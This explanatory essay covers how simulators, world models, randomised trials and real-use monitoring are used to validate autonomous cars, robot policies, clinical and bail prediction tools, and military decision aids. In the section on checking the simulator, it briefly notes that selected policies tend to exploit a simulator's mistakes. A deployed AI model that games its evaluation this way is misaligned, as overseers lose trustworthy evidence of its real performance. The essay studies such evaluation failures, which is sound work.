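The score combines nine such features and lies between 0 and 1. *Systematic Benchmarking of SUMO Against Data-Driven Traffic Simulators* (2025) lists four features that describe speed and acceleration, three that describe interaction (collisions, distance to the nearest object and time to collision) and two that describe position on the road. SUMO, a traffic simulator with hand-written rules, scored 0.653 on the 2024 version.

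A model can score highest on this measure and still produce poor traffic. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), the top-scoring model (0.755) collided more often and completed fewer of its journeys than a model that scored 0.725 and had learned mainly by driving among copies of itself.

The competition tests forecasting, because it compares simulated people with what real people did around a car that drove as it did in the recording. But the simulator has to make interventional predictions about how people would respond to manoeuvres the recorded car never made, and no change in the weighting would make the competition test those. To test them, a company would have to vary what its real cars do, for instance by starting some merges half a second earlier at random, and compare the real reactions with the simulated ones.

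### Rerunning fatal crashes

Waymo also uses simulation to estimate whether a car would have crashed if its safety driver had not taken over. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) describes the method. The simulation starts from the car's position and speed just before the takeover, runs the software on the recorded sensor data, and checks whether the simulated car overlaps with anyone's recorded position. If the vehicle behind would have driven into the car, Waymo simulates that driver's reaction as well.

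One form of simulator testing reruns real fatal crashes. Waymo started with every fatal crash in Chandler, Arizona, from 2008 to 2017 and, according to its blog post *Replaying real life* (2021), left out those its cars would not face, such as crashes outside the area and conditions in which they operate. Engineers reconstructed the rest in simulation and replaced a human driver with Waymo's software. Axios' *Waymo study* (2021) reports 72 reconstructed crashes.

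*Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes* (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, 2021) reports that the software prevented every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash. When it replaced the other driver, it prevented 82% of crashes and made another 10% less severe.

The 82% result is more informative than the perfect one because it measures how well the software responds to someone else's mistake. The perfect result is easier to achieve. When a drunk driver speeds through a red light and causes a crash, almost any software that obeys traffic lights would prevent it by driving that car instead.

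Each rerun of a crash is an individual counterfactual, so it needs assumptions about what would have stayed the same. The reconstructed speeds and positions have to be accurate, though they often come from evidence gathered after the crash. The other driver also has to behave as he did on the day, even though the car he now faces may have approached the junction more slowly. This assumption is reasonable for the last second before impact, but less so the earlier the two cars could have reacted to each other.

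The sample also contains only crashes that human drivers had. Software might avoid most of these and still cause crashes that people would easily avoid, which no collection of human crashes will include. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes Waymo's wider set of tests, which has more than 13,000 scenarios for San Francisco and Phoenix. Waymo checked these scenarios against events from its own road tests to see whether they covered the dangers its cars had met. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) says that neither simulation nor driving alone gives enough information to decide whether a system is ready.

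### Generated video as a test for robots

Robot developers find simulators harder to build because soft objects, liquids and cluttered kitchens are difficult to model by hand. Testing on real robots is slow. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites one project that needed 100 hours of human work for 2,500 runs. Several groups now use a learned world model in place of the robot's surroundings. The policy receives a generated image and picks an action, and the world model generates the next image. These steps repeat until a person or another program judges whether the robot finished its task.

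Google DeepMind tested robot policies inside a version of its video generator Veo that it had trained further on robot data. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) compares the simulator's predictions with more than 1,600 runs on a real two-armed robot. Eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. The simulator ranked the versions accurately, and its predicted success rates rose in line with the real ones but were consistently too low.

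The team measured agreement in two ways. The first was the correlation between predicted and real success rates, which ignores constant errors, so a world model that halved every success rate would still score 1. The second was mean maximum rank violation. For each policy, this measure finds the largest difference in real success rate between that policy and any other that the world model ranks in the wrong order relative to it, then averages these differences across policies. If two policies succeed 70% and 60% of the time and the world model reverses them, the violation is 0.10.

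The team then changed the scenes by adding unfamiliar toys, coloured cloths or new objects to pick up. The world model correctly predicted that new objects would hurt the best policy's performance most and extra toys on the table would hurt it least. The correlation was 0.86 and the rank violation was 0.06, but both figures come from only a handful of conditions.

It also found dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The team repeated these scenes with props and saw the same behaviour. The simulator doesn't have to be as reliable for this use, because a real test can confirm each failure it finds. However, failures it never generates remain undetected. The report also shows an object appearing from nowhere in one of the simulator's videos, and the runs lasted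 only eight seconds.

Later studies report even closer agreement. *RoboWorld* (2026) reproduced RoboArena, a leaderboard of policies tested on real robots, with a correlation of 0.989 over eight policies. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 over six policies and 540 evaluations. This second result is weaker evidence because the world model received the actions each policy had taken in the matching session. A robot that misses a cup usually reaches for it again, so the actions contain clues to what happened. In *RoboWorld*, the policy instead had to respond to the generated images.

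World models can overestimate or underestimate absolute success rates, so developers can't apply the same correction to all of them. In *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026), both world models overestimated success, although there were only five real runs for each policy and task. *DreamTrue* (2026) traces much of the overestimation in earlier models to failed grasps that the generated video shows as successes. In *PrimeSim* (2026), a model used for comparison underestimated the success rates of the three strongest policies by 12 to 18 percentage points.

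World models can also rank policies in the wrong order. Video generators start from noise and remove it in steps, and using fewer steps saves time. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) reports that with only two steps, some world models ranked the policy Octo above another, OpenVLA, the reverse of their order on real robots. A world model may also predict how often robots fail without predicting why. In *WorldFailBench* (2026), the model whose predicted success rates agreed best with the reference had a correlation of 0.597 for success rates but only 0.348 for failures in carrying out a movement. An engineer who used that model to decide what to repair could easily pick the wrong fault.

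Ma and colleagues compared seven world models, using 324,000 generated segments chained into complete runs. They concluded that the most important quality in a world model is that its video keeps following the robot's actions over a long run. Realistic images are a poor guide to which model to trust.

### Checking the simulator

A simulator also predicts the consequences of actions, so anyone who uses one to validate a planner has to validate the simulator too. If it is compared with another simulator, that one needs validating as well, and eventually there must be a comparison with observations of real actions and their results. Cao and colleagues validated their test against nuPlan, Wang and colleagues compared NAVSIM with Bench2Drive, and *PrimeSim* used a conventional robot simulator as its reference. None of these comparisons includes a real car or robot.

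Real-world spot checks are the most direct way to correct a simulator's error. The tester draws some cases at random, runs each one in the simulator and in the real world, and uses the average difference as a correction. Suppose a robot succeeds in 60% of 10,000 simulated runs. In 100 matched pairs, the real robot succeeds and the simulated one fails 20 times, and the reverse happens 5 times. The simulated success rate is therefore 15 points too low, and the corrected rate is 75%.

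The correction removes the bias but may not reduce the number of real runs needed. The corrected figure has a 95% margin of error of about ±9 points, while the 100 real runs alone would have given 75% with a margin of about ±8.5. The 10,000 simulated runs add no precision here because the simulator is wrong too often about individual runs. If the outcomes differed in only 5 of the 100 pairs, the margin would fall to about ±4 points.

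A high rank correlation may be enough for the many developers who only want to know which of several versions is best. But a correlation measured on policies of widely varying quality may not hold for the versions a developer usually has to choose between, which differ by a few percentage points. *PrimeSim* put eight policies in exactly the right order, but their success rates ran from 29% to 85%. Developers who keep selecting the highest-scoring version will also tend to pick policies that exploit the simulator's mistakes, just as a planner picks actions that its world model overrates, so the correlation has to be measured again on the new policies. A ranking also can't show whether the best version is safe enough to release.

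How much evidence a simulator needs depends on what it is for. ASME V&V 40, a standard that the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018 for computer models of medical devices, sets out a procedure for deciding this. The developer states the question the model will help to answer and the exact role it will play, then rates the risk of relying on it. That risk depends on how much the decision rests on the model compared with other evidence, and on how bad the results of a wrong decision would be. The higher the risk, the stronger the evidence required before anyone uses the model.

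The same reasoning applies to driving. A simulator that helps engineers choose which of two versions to try on a closed track has little influence, and a mistake wastes an afternoon. One that provides the main argument for removing the safety driver needs far stronger support, including real tests in the kind of traffic the car will drive in. The standard doesn't supply this evidence, but it requires the evidence to fit the stated use, so a developer can't validate a simulator on dry motorways and then cite the result for icy city streets.

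### Proofs that depend on a world model

Some researchers hope to replace at least some testing with mathematical proof. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) describes a family of approaches with three components: a world model, a safety specification that states which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof that the system meets the specification or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. Either way, it holds "with respect to the world model".

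A car travelling at 10 metres per second that takes half a second to react and brakes at 5 m/s² needs 2.5 seconds to stop. If the world model assumes that no pedestrian moves faster than 3 metres per second, an engineer can prove that the car will stop before anyone who starts more than 7.5 metres from its path can step in front of it. A child on an electric scooter at 6 metres per second covers 15 metres in that time, so the car can still hit her even though the proof contains no mistake.

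Critics argue that this problem is worst where a guarantee would be most valuable. Engineers have good equations for brakes, but nobody has equations of that quality for crowds, diseases or the ways people might misuse a capable AI system. A proof also can't cover a route to harm that the model leaves out.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the world model needs only enough detail for the specification in question, and that where it is uncertain, it should err toward including more possibilities than will really occur. They also allow a set of world models, or a probability distribution over them, instead of a single model.

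A cautious model answers the objection for narrow tasks, but it limits what the system can do. If the model lets pedestrians move at up to 12 metres per second, the proof covers the scooter, but only for people more than 30 metres from the car's path. On a city street someone is nearly always closer than that, so the car would have to drive very slowly. It is much harder to say what a cautious model would have to include for an AI system that gives advice on medicine or politics.

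A proof covers every case the model allows, while a million simulated runs can miss a rare combination of events. Engineers also have to write down the proof's assumptions, such as the 3-metre limit, which other people can then dispute or check. But in the terms used for the drug-dose program, a proof is verification, so somebody still has to measure how fast people move in the streets where the car will drive.

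## Trials and monitoring in real use

A randomised trial assigns each case at random either to a decision system, which acts or advises, or to people following their usual practice. For example, a computer might pick at random whether each new patient gets the drug a program recommends or the drug her doctor prefers. Random assignment removes confounding because both groups get about the same mix of patients, even in traits that nobody recorded. If 75% of 1,000 patients recover in the program's group and 70% of 1,000 in the doctors' group, the program's estimated benefit is 5 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about ±4 points.

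A randomised trial measures the effect of whatever was assigned at random. Many trials randomise access to a program's advice and leave the decision to a person, so they measure the combined effect of the program and its users. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot in which some caseworkers, picked at random, could use a tool that recommended the best training scheme for each jobseeker. The caseworkers largely ignored the tool, so the pilot provided little evidence about the quality of its recommendations. In a six-year trial at Georgia State University, an advising scheme based on student data raised graduation rates by 7 percentage points. That is evidence for the whole scheme, including the advisers' time, and doesn't show how much the data contributed.

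### When one case affects another

Randomly assigning individuals measures a system's benefit correctly only if one person's treatment doesn't affect another's outcome. Suppose a hospital has 20 intensive-care beds for 100 patients, and 90% survive with a bed and 60% without one. Under usual practice, 66% of patients survive. The hospital then uses a program to request beds for a random half of the patients. Because its requests are marked urgent, those patients get 15 of the 20 beds. In that half 69% survive, compared with 63% in the other half. The trial appears to show a 6-point benefit, but the program has only moved beds from one group to the other. If the hospital used it for everyone, survival would still be 66%.

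A cluster trial avoids this by randomising whole hospitals, wards or doctors. It also keeps a doctor who has learned from the program's advice from applying it to patients in the comparison group. The cost is precision, because patients in the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes. With m patients in each cluster and a correlation of ρ between their outcomes, the variance grows by a factor of

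1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 hospitals with 100 patients each and a correlation of 0.05, this factor is 5.95, so the 2,000 patients provide about as much information as 336 patients in an individually randomised trial.

Some trials have only one cluster. A taxi company can't give half of a city's passengers a new dispatch program without affecting the other half, because they all share the same cars. In a switchback design, the company switches the whole city between the old and new programs, for example by choosing one at random for each two-hour period. After a switch, the cars start where the previous program left them, so analysts often discard the first part of each period. Switchbacks don't suit treatments whose effects last for months.

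### A trial of bail recommendations

In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers ran a randomised trial of a system that recommends what judges should do with people who have just been arrested. A judge can release someone on a signature bond, which requires no payment up front, or demand cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) calculates risk scores from a person's age and nine facts about their criminal history, and the system turns the scores into a recommendation. Imai (2026), in *Evaluating AI and Machine Learning Algorithms for Causal Inference*, says that the PSA "is not an AI". It is only a set of weighted scores, but the same trial design would work for a more complex program.

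From mid-2017 to 2019, a computer calculated the PSA for every case, and a lottery decided whether the judge saw it. The researchers could therefore compare the judge's decision with the recommendation in both groups:

| Judge's decision and PSA recommendation | Judge did not see the PSA (943 cases) | Judge saw the PSA (948 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Both signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 543 (57.3%) |
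| Judge signature bond, PSA cash bail | 195 (20.7%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge cash bail, PSA signature bond | 89 (9.4%) | 70 (7.4%) |
| Both cash bail | 149 (15.8%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Decisions agreed with the PSA's recommendations 76% of the time when decision-makers saw them, compared with 70% when they didn't. The share of people who had to post cash bail stayed at about 25%, so the recommendations changed which people had to post bail more than they changed the number who did.

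More agreement is an improvement only if the decisions get better. Imai counts two kinds of error. A false negative is a signature bond for someone who then commits a crime (or, in separate analyses, misses a court date or commits a violent crime). A false positive is cash bail for someone who would not have done so on a signature bond. Nobody can observe a false positive, because the judge didn't give that person a signature bond.

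The lottery still reveals the difference in false positives between the groups. In an invented example with 1,000 people in each group, judges without the scores give signature bonds to 600 people who cause no trouble and 150 who commit a crime. Judges with the scores give them to 610 and 130. Let N be the number in each group who would cause no trouble on a signature bond. We don't know N, but randomisation makes it about the same in both groups. There are N − 600 false positives without the scores and N − 610 with them, so the scores prevent 10. They also prevent 20 false negatives, which makes 30 fewer errors.

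Imai applied this method to the real trial and found that the PSA did not improve judges' decisions. One possible reason is that judges who saw the scores in half their cases learned to anticipate them in the rest, which would make the two groups of cases more alike.

Imai also asks what would happen if the PSA alone made the decisions, although no group in the trial tested this. In the first group, 89 people had to post cash bail against the PSA's recommendation. Following the PSA would have removed an error for each person who would have caused no trouble and added one for each of the others. These cases alone leave a range of about 19 percentage points (2 × 9.4%) for the difference in error rates. Combining both groups narrows the range.

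Even so, Imai concludes that the PSA alone is less accurate than the judges. The evidence clearly favours the judges if unnecessary cash bail is considered a serious harm, but it is ambiguous if the main concern is preventing crime. Llama 3, a language model that has since been superseded, also did worse than the judges when given the same facts as the PSA. The judges had an advantage in this comparison because they may also have a police statement and hear from a defence lawyer.

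### Evaluating rules that were not in the trial

A trial that randomises the treatments themselves provides a log without confounding, which analysts can use for off-policy evaluation. Imai's estimate for a new treatment rule is a simple form of importance sampling:

value of the rule = (1/n₁) × (sum of outcomes for treated patients the rule would treat) + (1/n₀) × (sum of outcomes for untreated patients the rule would not treat)

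Here n₁ and n₀ are the numbers of treated and untreated patients in the trial. Suppose each group has 250 severe cases and 250 mild ones, and a program would treat only the severe ones. If 175 of the treated severe patients and 200 of the untreated mild patients recover, the estimated recovery rate under the program's rule is 175/500 + 200/500, or 75%.

To judge whether the program picks the right patients, Imai compares its rule with treating the same share of patients at random. If 50% of severe patients recover without treatment, and treatment makes no difference to mild ones, treating a random half would give a recovery rate of 70%, 5 points below the program's 75%. Treating everyone would also give 75%, but the program uses half as much treatment.

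Real gains from personalisation can be small. Imai applied the method to data on 1,911 pupils from an American experiment that randomly assigned children to small or regular kindergarten classes. Three learning algorithms each produced one rule for each of three test scores. The gains over assigning the same number of small-class places at random ranged from 0.05 to 2.29 points, and only two of the nine were more than twice their standard error. By comparison, small classes raised average maths scores by 5.78 points.

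Analysts have to learn a rule on one set of data and test it on another. They also need wider confidence intervals if they choose a group because its results look good. In simulations, Imai's intervals, which allow for that choice, covered the true effect 95–96% of the time, compared with 70–87% for ordinary intervals. He applied his intervals to a trial of oestrogen in 252 men with advanced prostate cancer, where the average effect on survival was close to zero. One algorithm selected 19% of the men, with an estimated average gain of 27 months and a lower 90% confidence limit of 4.5 months. But another selected 32%, and a third selected 91% without convincing evidence of any benefit, so the trial doesn't settle which men should take the drug.

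An average gain of 27 months also doesn't mean that every man gained, since even a perfect trial doesn't establish the effect on each individual.

### Updating a model after its trial

Developers often update AI models after a trial, whereas a drug stays the same. In *Just Trial Once*, Chen and Oberst (2025) work out how much can be learned about a new version from an earlier trial. Imai's method for untried rules usually isn't enough, because these trials randomise which model a hospital uses, and each model always gives the same output for the same patient data. As a result, some kinds of patient never receive certain outputs.

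Suppose some hospitals in a trial have a program that raises an alert when a patient's risk score exceeds 70, and the others have no alerts. If the developer raises the threshold to 80, patients scoring between 70 and 80 will no longer trigger an alert, and the developer can use data from the hospitals without the program to see how such patients fare. But if the developer lowers it to 60, patients scoring between 60 and 70 will trigger alerts, which none of them did in the trial. If these patients make up 10% of the total, the survival rate under the new version is uncertain by at least 10 percentage points.

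Chen and Oberst make three main assumptions:

- For a given output, patients do at least as well if the model is more accurate. Doctors may ignore a correct alert from a program that raises many false alarms.
- When the model gives a neutral output, such as no alert, doctors act as they would without a model.
- The outcome has a known minimum and maximum.

A trial with at least two models that differ in accuracy can refute either assumption about doctors' responses. If patients who would get the same output from both models do worse under the more accurate one, better accuracy does not always help. If patients without alerts do better or worse in one group than similar patients in another, the absence of an alert isn't neutral. I expect this in some hospitals, because a doctor who relies on a program may check less often when it raises no alert.

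The simulation shows why a developer shouldn't simply release the most accurate version. It has four equally common types of patient, whose risks of developing a disease are 90%, 70%, 60% and 50%. Doctors already watch the 90% group closely, so an alert raises survival in that group by only about 10 percentage points, compared with at least 50 in the others. The figures below follow from the simulation's probabilities, and the bounds leave out sampling error.

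| Model | Raises alerts for patients at a risk of | Accuracy | True survival | Bounds from the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alerts, in the trial | None | 32.5% | 30% | |
| Model 1, in the trial | 70% | 42.5% | 44% | |
| Model 2, in the trial | 60% and 50% | 37.5% | 57% | |
| New model 1 | 70%, 60% and 50% | 47.5% | 71% | 70–83% |
| New model 2 | 90% and 70% | 62.5% | 48% | 36–63% |

New model 2 is much more accurate, but new model 1 saves more patients. The trial is enough to show this because the two models' bounds don't overlap. The bounds for new model 2 are wide mainly because no model in the trial raised alerts for the 90% group.

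Chen and Oberst therefore recommend putting several models with different outputs in the same trial. Adding a program that always raises an alert would cover every case in theory, but doctors would soon ignore it, so their response to it would reveal little about how they respond to useful alerts. The bounds also can't be narrowed without further assumptions, and a single accuracy figure may hide that doctors trust a model for some patients and not for others.

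### Shadow mode

Before a program affects anyone, its developers can run it in shadow mode, where it receives live data and records what it would do, but nobody carries out its choices. This tests whether the data arrive on time and whether the program recognises what is present. It can also test the program's forecasts of what happens under current practice and show how often the program agrees with the people in charge.

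In shadow mode, a program records its choices but doctors decide the treatment, so the test doesn't show what the program's choices would have led to when the doctors chose differently. Suppose the program agrees with doctors about 900 of 1,000 patients. The other 100 get the doctors' drugs. Anywhere from none to all of those 100 might have survived on the program's choices, so the worst-case bounds on survival under the program are 10 percentage points wide.

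In driving, shadow mode is an open-loop test on live data. If the software would have changed lanes and the human driver did not, engineers can't learn whether the lane change would have been safe.

### Letting a system do more over time

Shadow mode can still help people decide what to let a system do next. In *Trustworthy Autonomy*, Porter, McAnally and colleagues (2020) propose this for military systems that are too dangerous to test live and too hard to simulate convincingly. They base the idea on how doctors are trained. A junior surgeon starts with low-risk tasks under supervision, while a senior colleague asks what she would do in harder cases. As she shows competence, she gets riskier tasks and less supervision.

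Evaluators might first approve an autonomous aircraft for reconnaissance only. During real missions, it would record when it would have used electronic attack, such as jamming. If the evaluators found those decisions sound, they could approve electronic attack, with a person authorising each use. Later approvals could reduce the supervision or add riskier tasks.

Monitoring a system in real use requires built-in recording, because only the system itself can log what it perceived, which options it considered and what it chose. Porter and colleagues want developers to include the recorder, and a secure way to transfer and store the data, from the start. An enemy who can read the records could work out how the system makes decisions, and one who can alter them could corrupt its training or evaluation.

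The proposal is sensible, but the shadow records are weaker evidence for each promotion than they may seem. Evaluators, like the senior surgeon, judge whether a decision looks right, and they may share the system's mistaken beliefs about the decision's results. The supervised stage provides the first direct evidence of consequences, but only for the actions a supervisor allowed. If she blocks every action that looks risky, a good record shows only that the system is safe under her supervision.

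### Rare accidents and fleet mileage

A trial of ordinary size can easily miss a rare harm. If a program kills one patient in 10,000, there is about a 90% chance that a trial that uses it on 1,000 patients will include no such death. In 2016, researchers at the RAND Corporation estimated that a fleet of self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a fatal crash to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than that of American drivers. The rule of three gives the same figure, since Americans drove roughly 92 million miles per death and three times that is about 275 million.

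Waymo reported in September 2026 that its cars had driven over 270 million miles without a human driver by the end of June. The company calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths. Its more detailed figures, for the 220.6 million miles to the end of March, give these rates per million miles:

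| Type of crash | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.23 |
| Any reported injury | 0.71 | 3.91 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.30 | 1.68 |

The figures imply about 3 crashes with serious injuries or deaths, compared with about 50 expected from the benchmark. A count as low as 3 would be rare if the true expected number were above about 9, so chance alone can't explain the difference. If the benchmark is right, the true reduction is probably more than 80%.

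The benchmark matters because nobody randomly assigned trips to Waymo's cars or human drivers. Waymo bases it on police-reported crashes in the counties where its cars operate, excludes motorways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. These adjustments are reasonable but incomplete. For example, the data don't allow a full adjustment for time of day, and the estimate of unreported crashes is national. The choice of place makes a large difference, since the human injury benchmark is 7.25 per million miles in San Francisco and 2.03 in Phoenix.

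The reduction also varies by crash type. Waymo's cars had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but only 48% fewer rear-end injury crashes. Waymo counts crashes regardless of fault, so other drivers may have caused many of the rear-end ones.

This is strong evidence that the fleet has had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers on similar streets. It doesn't establish the fatality rate, because the published category combines deaths with serious injuries, and the RAND estimate assumed no fatal crashes. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026), so the results don't extend to country roads. The software also changed over the years in which the miles accumulated, and a new version could have a fault that the earlier miles can't reveal. Updates raise the same problem that Chen and Oberst describe for hospitals.

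### When a prediction makes itself come true

Once people act on a model's predictions, their actions affect the outcomes that monitors use to check it. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, give the example of radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. The treatment has side effects, so a hospital reserves it for the patients who a model predicts will live longest. The model predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumour grows. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiotherapy.

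Suppose the hospital has 500 patients with fast-growing tumours and 500 with slow-growing ones, and used to treat them all. Of those with fast-growing tumours, 40% survive six months with treatment and 20% without it. For slow-growing tumours, the rate is 70% either way. The model correctly predicts 40% and 70%, and the hospital stops treating patients whose predicted survival is below 50%.

| | Before the model | After the model |
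|---|---|---|
| Survival with fast-growing tumours | 40% | 20% |
| Survival with slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Deaths within six months, of 1,000 patients | 450 | 550 |
| Model's AUC | 0.65 | 0.75 |

The model has led to 100 more deaths, yet its AUC has risen, because patients with fast-growing tumours now die even more often than the others. A hospital that monitored only AUC would conclude that the model had improved. A model retrained on the new records would predict 20% survival for these patients, which would seem to justify withholding treatment.

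Conversely, a useful model can appear to perform poorly. Suppose two equally large groups have heart-attack risks of 30% and 10%, and doctors start giving the high-risk group a preventive drug that lowers its risk to 12%. The AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53 because the two groups now have similar risks. A hospital might then withdraw the model for poor performance, even though its AUC fell because it had helped prevent heart attacks.

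van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in a simple setting, the change in AUC does reveal whether a model did harm, but only to someone who knows how doctors treated patients before:

| New rule | Earlier practice | If AUC rises | If AUC falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat patients predicted to do well | Treat everyone | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat patients predicted to do well | Treat no one | Benefit | Harm |
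| Treat patients at high risk | Treat everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients at high risk | Treat no one | Harm | Benefit |

The setting has two groups of patients, the same patient mix before and after, and an earlier practice of treating everyone alike. Few hospitals are this simple, and van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest using the table only to look back at models that hospitals adopted without a proper evaluation.

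Checking calibration would reveal the radiotherapy model's error, since it predicts 40% survival for patients of whom only 20% now survive. But good calibration is not reassuring. The paper proves that if a model is calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it, the model either left treatment unchanged or changed it only for patients whose outcome didn't depend on the treatment. The paper concludes that such a model is useless for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because the proof concerns only the predicted outcome. If the hospital had withdrawn radiotherapy from patients with slow-growing tumours, survival and calibration would have stayed the same, and those patients would have avoided the side effects.

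They therefore want hospitals to monitor treatment decisions and patient outcomes as well as predictions. Comparing outcomes before and after a model's introduction is a weak test, because other things change too. Liu and colleagues describe a Kentucky law that made judges give more weight to risk scores but also directed them to release most low- and moderate-risk defendants without cash bail, so a change in release rates can't be attributed to the scores alone. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend a cluster trial in which some doctors, chosen at random, have access to the model and others don't, so that outcomes under usual practice can still be observed.

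### People who adapt to a known rule

Loan applicants can pay off a debt because they know the bank will look at it. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Strategic Agents via Local Disclosure* (Vo, Reddy and colleagues, 2026) studies how to evaluate a new policy when people respond in this way. Standard estimates from past records assume that a new policy will face the same mix of people as the old one.

In their model, an applicant weighs a better chance of approval against the effort of changing. Suppose a bank approves 30% of applicants with high debts and 80% of those with low debts. Paying off her debt raises an applicant's chance by 50 percentage points, so she does it if that gain is worth more to her than the effort. If the bank changes the rates to 20% and 90%, the gain is 70 points, and more people will pay off their debts. If 40% of indebted applicants did so under the old policy and 60%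 would under the new one, an estimate of the new policy's results based on the old applicants would include too few people who pay off their debts.

The bank's records often can't show how people would respond to a different policy, because two applicants with the same low debt may have started from very different positions. Vo and colleagues propose that the bank keep its full policy private and give each rejected applicant a few suggested changes, with the chance of approval after each. The bank then sees the applicant's original details, the options offered and the choice made. It can use many such choices to estimate how difficult people find the changes and predict how they would respond to another policy.

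The method depends on strong assumptions. Vo and colleagues assume that applicants consider only the suggested changes and don't influence one another, and that the bank knows the relative effort each change takes. They assume that how much this effort matters to different people follows a particular statistical distribution. They also assume that unrecorded influences on repayment are unrelated to applicants' features. This last assumption could easily fail if the people who pay off a debt to get a loan are also more careful with money.

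A randomised trial can miss this adaptation too. If a bank quietly applies a new rule to a random half of its applicants for a month, nobody has time to learn the rule and respond to it. The trial correctly measures how the rule works on people who don't know about it, but the bank may get a different result a year later, once applicants have learned what it rewards.

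## Advice on decisions that happen once

A bank that changes its lending rule can observe how thousands of applicants respond, but a general who decides to attack a town today gets one result and cannot rerun the battle to see what would have happened if the attack had been delayed. Military staffs used computer models to advise on such decisions long before current AI systems, and attempts to validate those models go back decades.

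### Awareness, planning and prediction

*Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024) sorts the proposed uses of AI in military decisions into three groups. Situational awareness includes mapping friendly and enemy forces and spotting unusual ship movements. Planning and execution includes resupply, matching weapons to targets and generating courses of action (the alternative plans a staff puts to its commander). Prediction ranges from forecasting when a vehicle will need maintenance to estimating how likely a course of action is to succeed.

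The advice for one-time decisions is to give predictions extra scrutiny unless they rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data, as a prediction of where a ballistic missile will land does. One reason is that data are scarce. Historians can supply at most a few hundred uprisings to learn from, and enemies hide their most valuable weapons. The data are also skewed, because some units report badly and some adversaries are good at deception.

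Some uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. A million tosses can show that a coin is fair, but not how the next toss will land. Probasco and colleagues compare predicting an enemy's move to predicting an opponent's in rock, paper, scissors. If the opponent chooses at random, even the best predictor is right only a third of the time. An opponent who learns about the predictor has a reason to start choosing at random.

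Much of the planning group needs the same scrutiny, because recommending a target or a supply route is also a claim about consequences. Testers can separately check whether the system correctly identifies an object on the map as a tank, as they would for any perception system.

Probasco and colleagues also suggest more careful wording. Software could report that unrest followed in 90% of past cases with the same warning signs, instead of announcing a 90% chance of an uprising. This is better because it prompts the commander to ask how many cases there were. If unrest followed in 9 out of 10 cases, the 95% interval runs from about 55% to nearly 100%. But with either wording, the commander still wouldn't know whether sending in troops would prevent the uprising or start it.

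### What the adoption figures measure

The American military has quickly adopted the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources to help staff choose targets. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) reports that the system's first experiment, in 2020, did not go especially well. By 2022, 20 people in one army corps were using it to do targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. It had 20,000 active users by 2025, and every combatant command had licences by early 2026.

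These figures measure staffing and uptake. They don't show whether the 20 people chose better targets than the 2,000 did. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco acknowledge that their knowledge of current systems is limited, partly because of secrecy.

They also propose two other uses, neither of which is a finished tool yet. One would plan ammunition resupply for artillery units, and the other would shorten the 72 hours planners now need to prepare a day's air sorties. Both would be easier to validate than advice on whether to attack. Artillery units need ammunition repeatedly, so an army could give the software to some of them at random, as in the trials described earlier, and compare how often units with and without it ran short.

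CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recommends certifying units regularly and documenting failures. Both would help, but incident records cover only what people did. If software ranks the best plan fifth and the commander has a modest success with the plan it ranked first, nobody will report an incident.

There is also a gap in the rules, because the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, doesn't cover software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point this out in *AI Decision Support Systems*. They argue that such software narrows the options before a person sees them, but has escaped scrutiny because people presume that it leaves human judgement intact.

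### Combat models on a "base of sand"

Similar complaints are more than thirty years old. Davis and Blumenthal (1991), in *The Base of Sand Problem*, called the US Defense Department's approach to combat modelling "fatally flawed". They thought the department focused too much on computers and displays, paid too little attention to whether the models were right, and spent little on collecting historical data. Military organisations might accept a new model because it produced the same results as the old one faster, or because its results matched a senior officer's impressions.

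When NATO considered deep cuts to its forces in 1989, policymakers asked how small those forces could safely become. Analysts' estimates ranged from 15 to 45 divisions, and those presenting them did not at first mention the disagreement. In November 1990, when the United States was considering an attack on Iraqi forces in Kuwait, most analysts' models covered almost nothing but American defence. The models used in war games also understated the effects of surprise and fast manoeuvre, so some officers wrongly concluded that attacks fail without a big numerical advantage.

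According to Davis and Blumenthal, the raw ratio of forces has no relationship to who won past battles, but the results make sense once a model includes terrain, preparation and fighting quality. Some of these values may be unknown before a battle, so a model can explain past battles well and still be unreliable at predicting the next one.

### A test on 76 past battles

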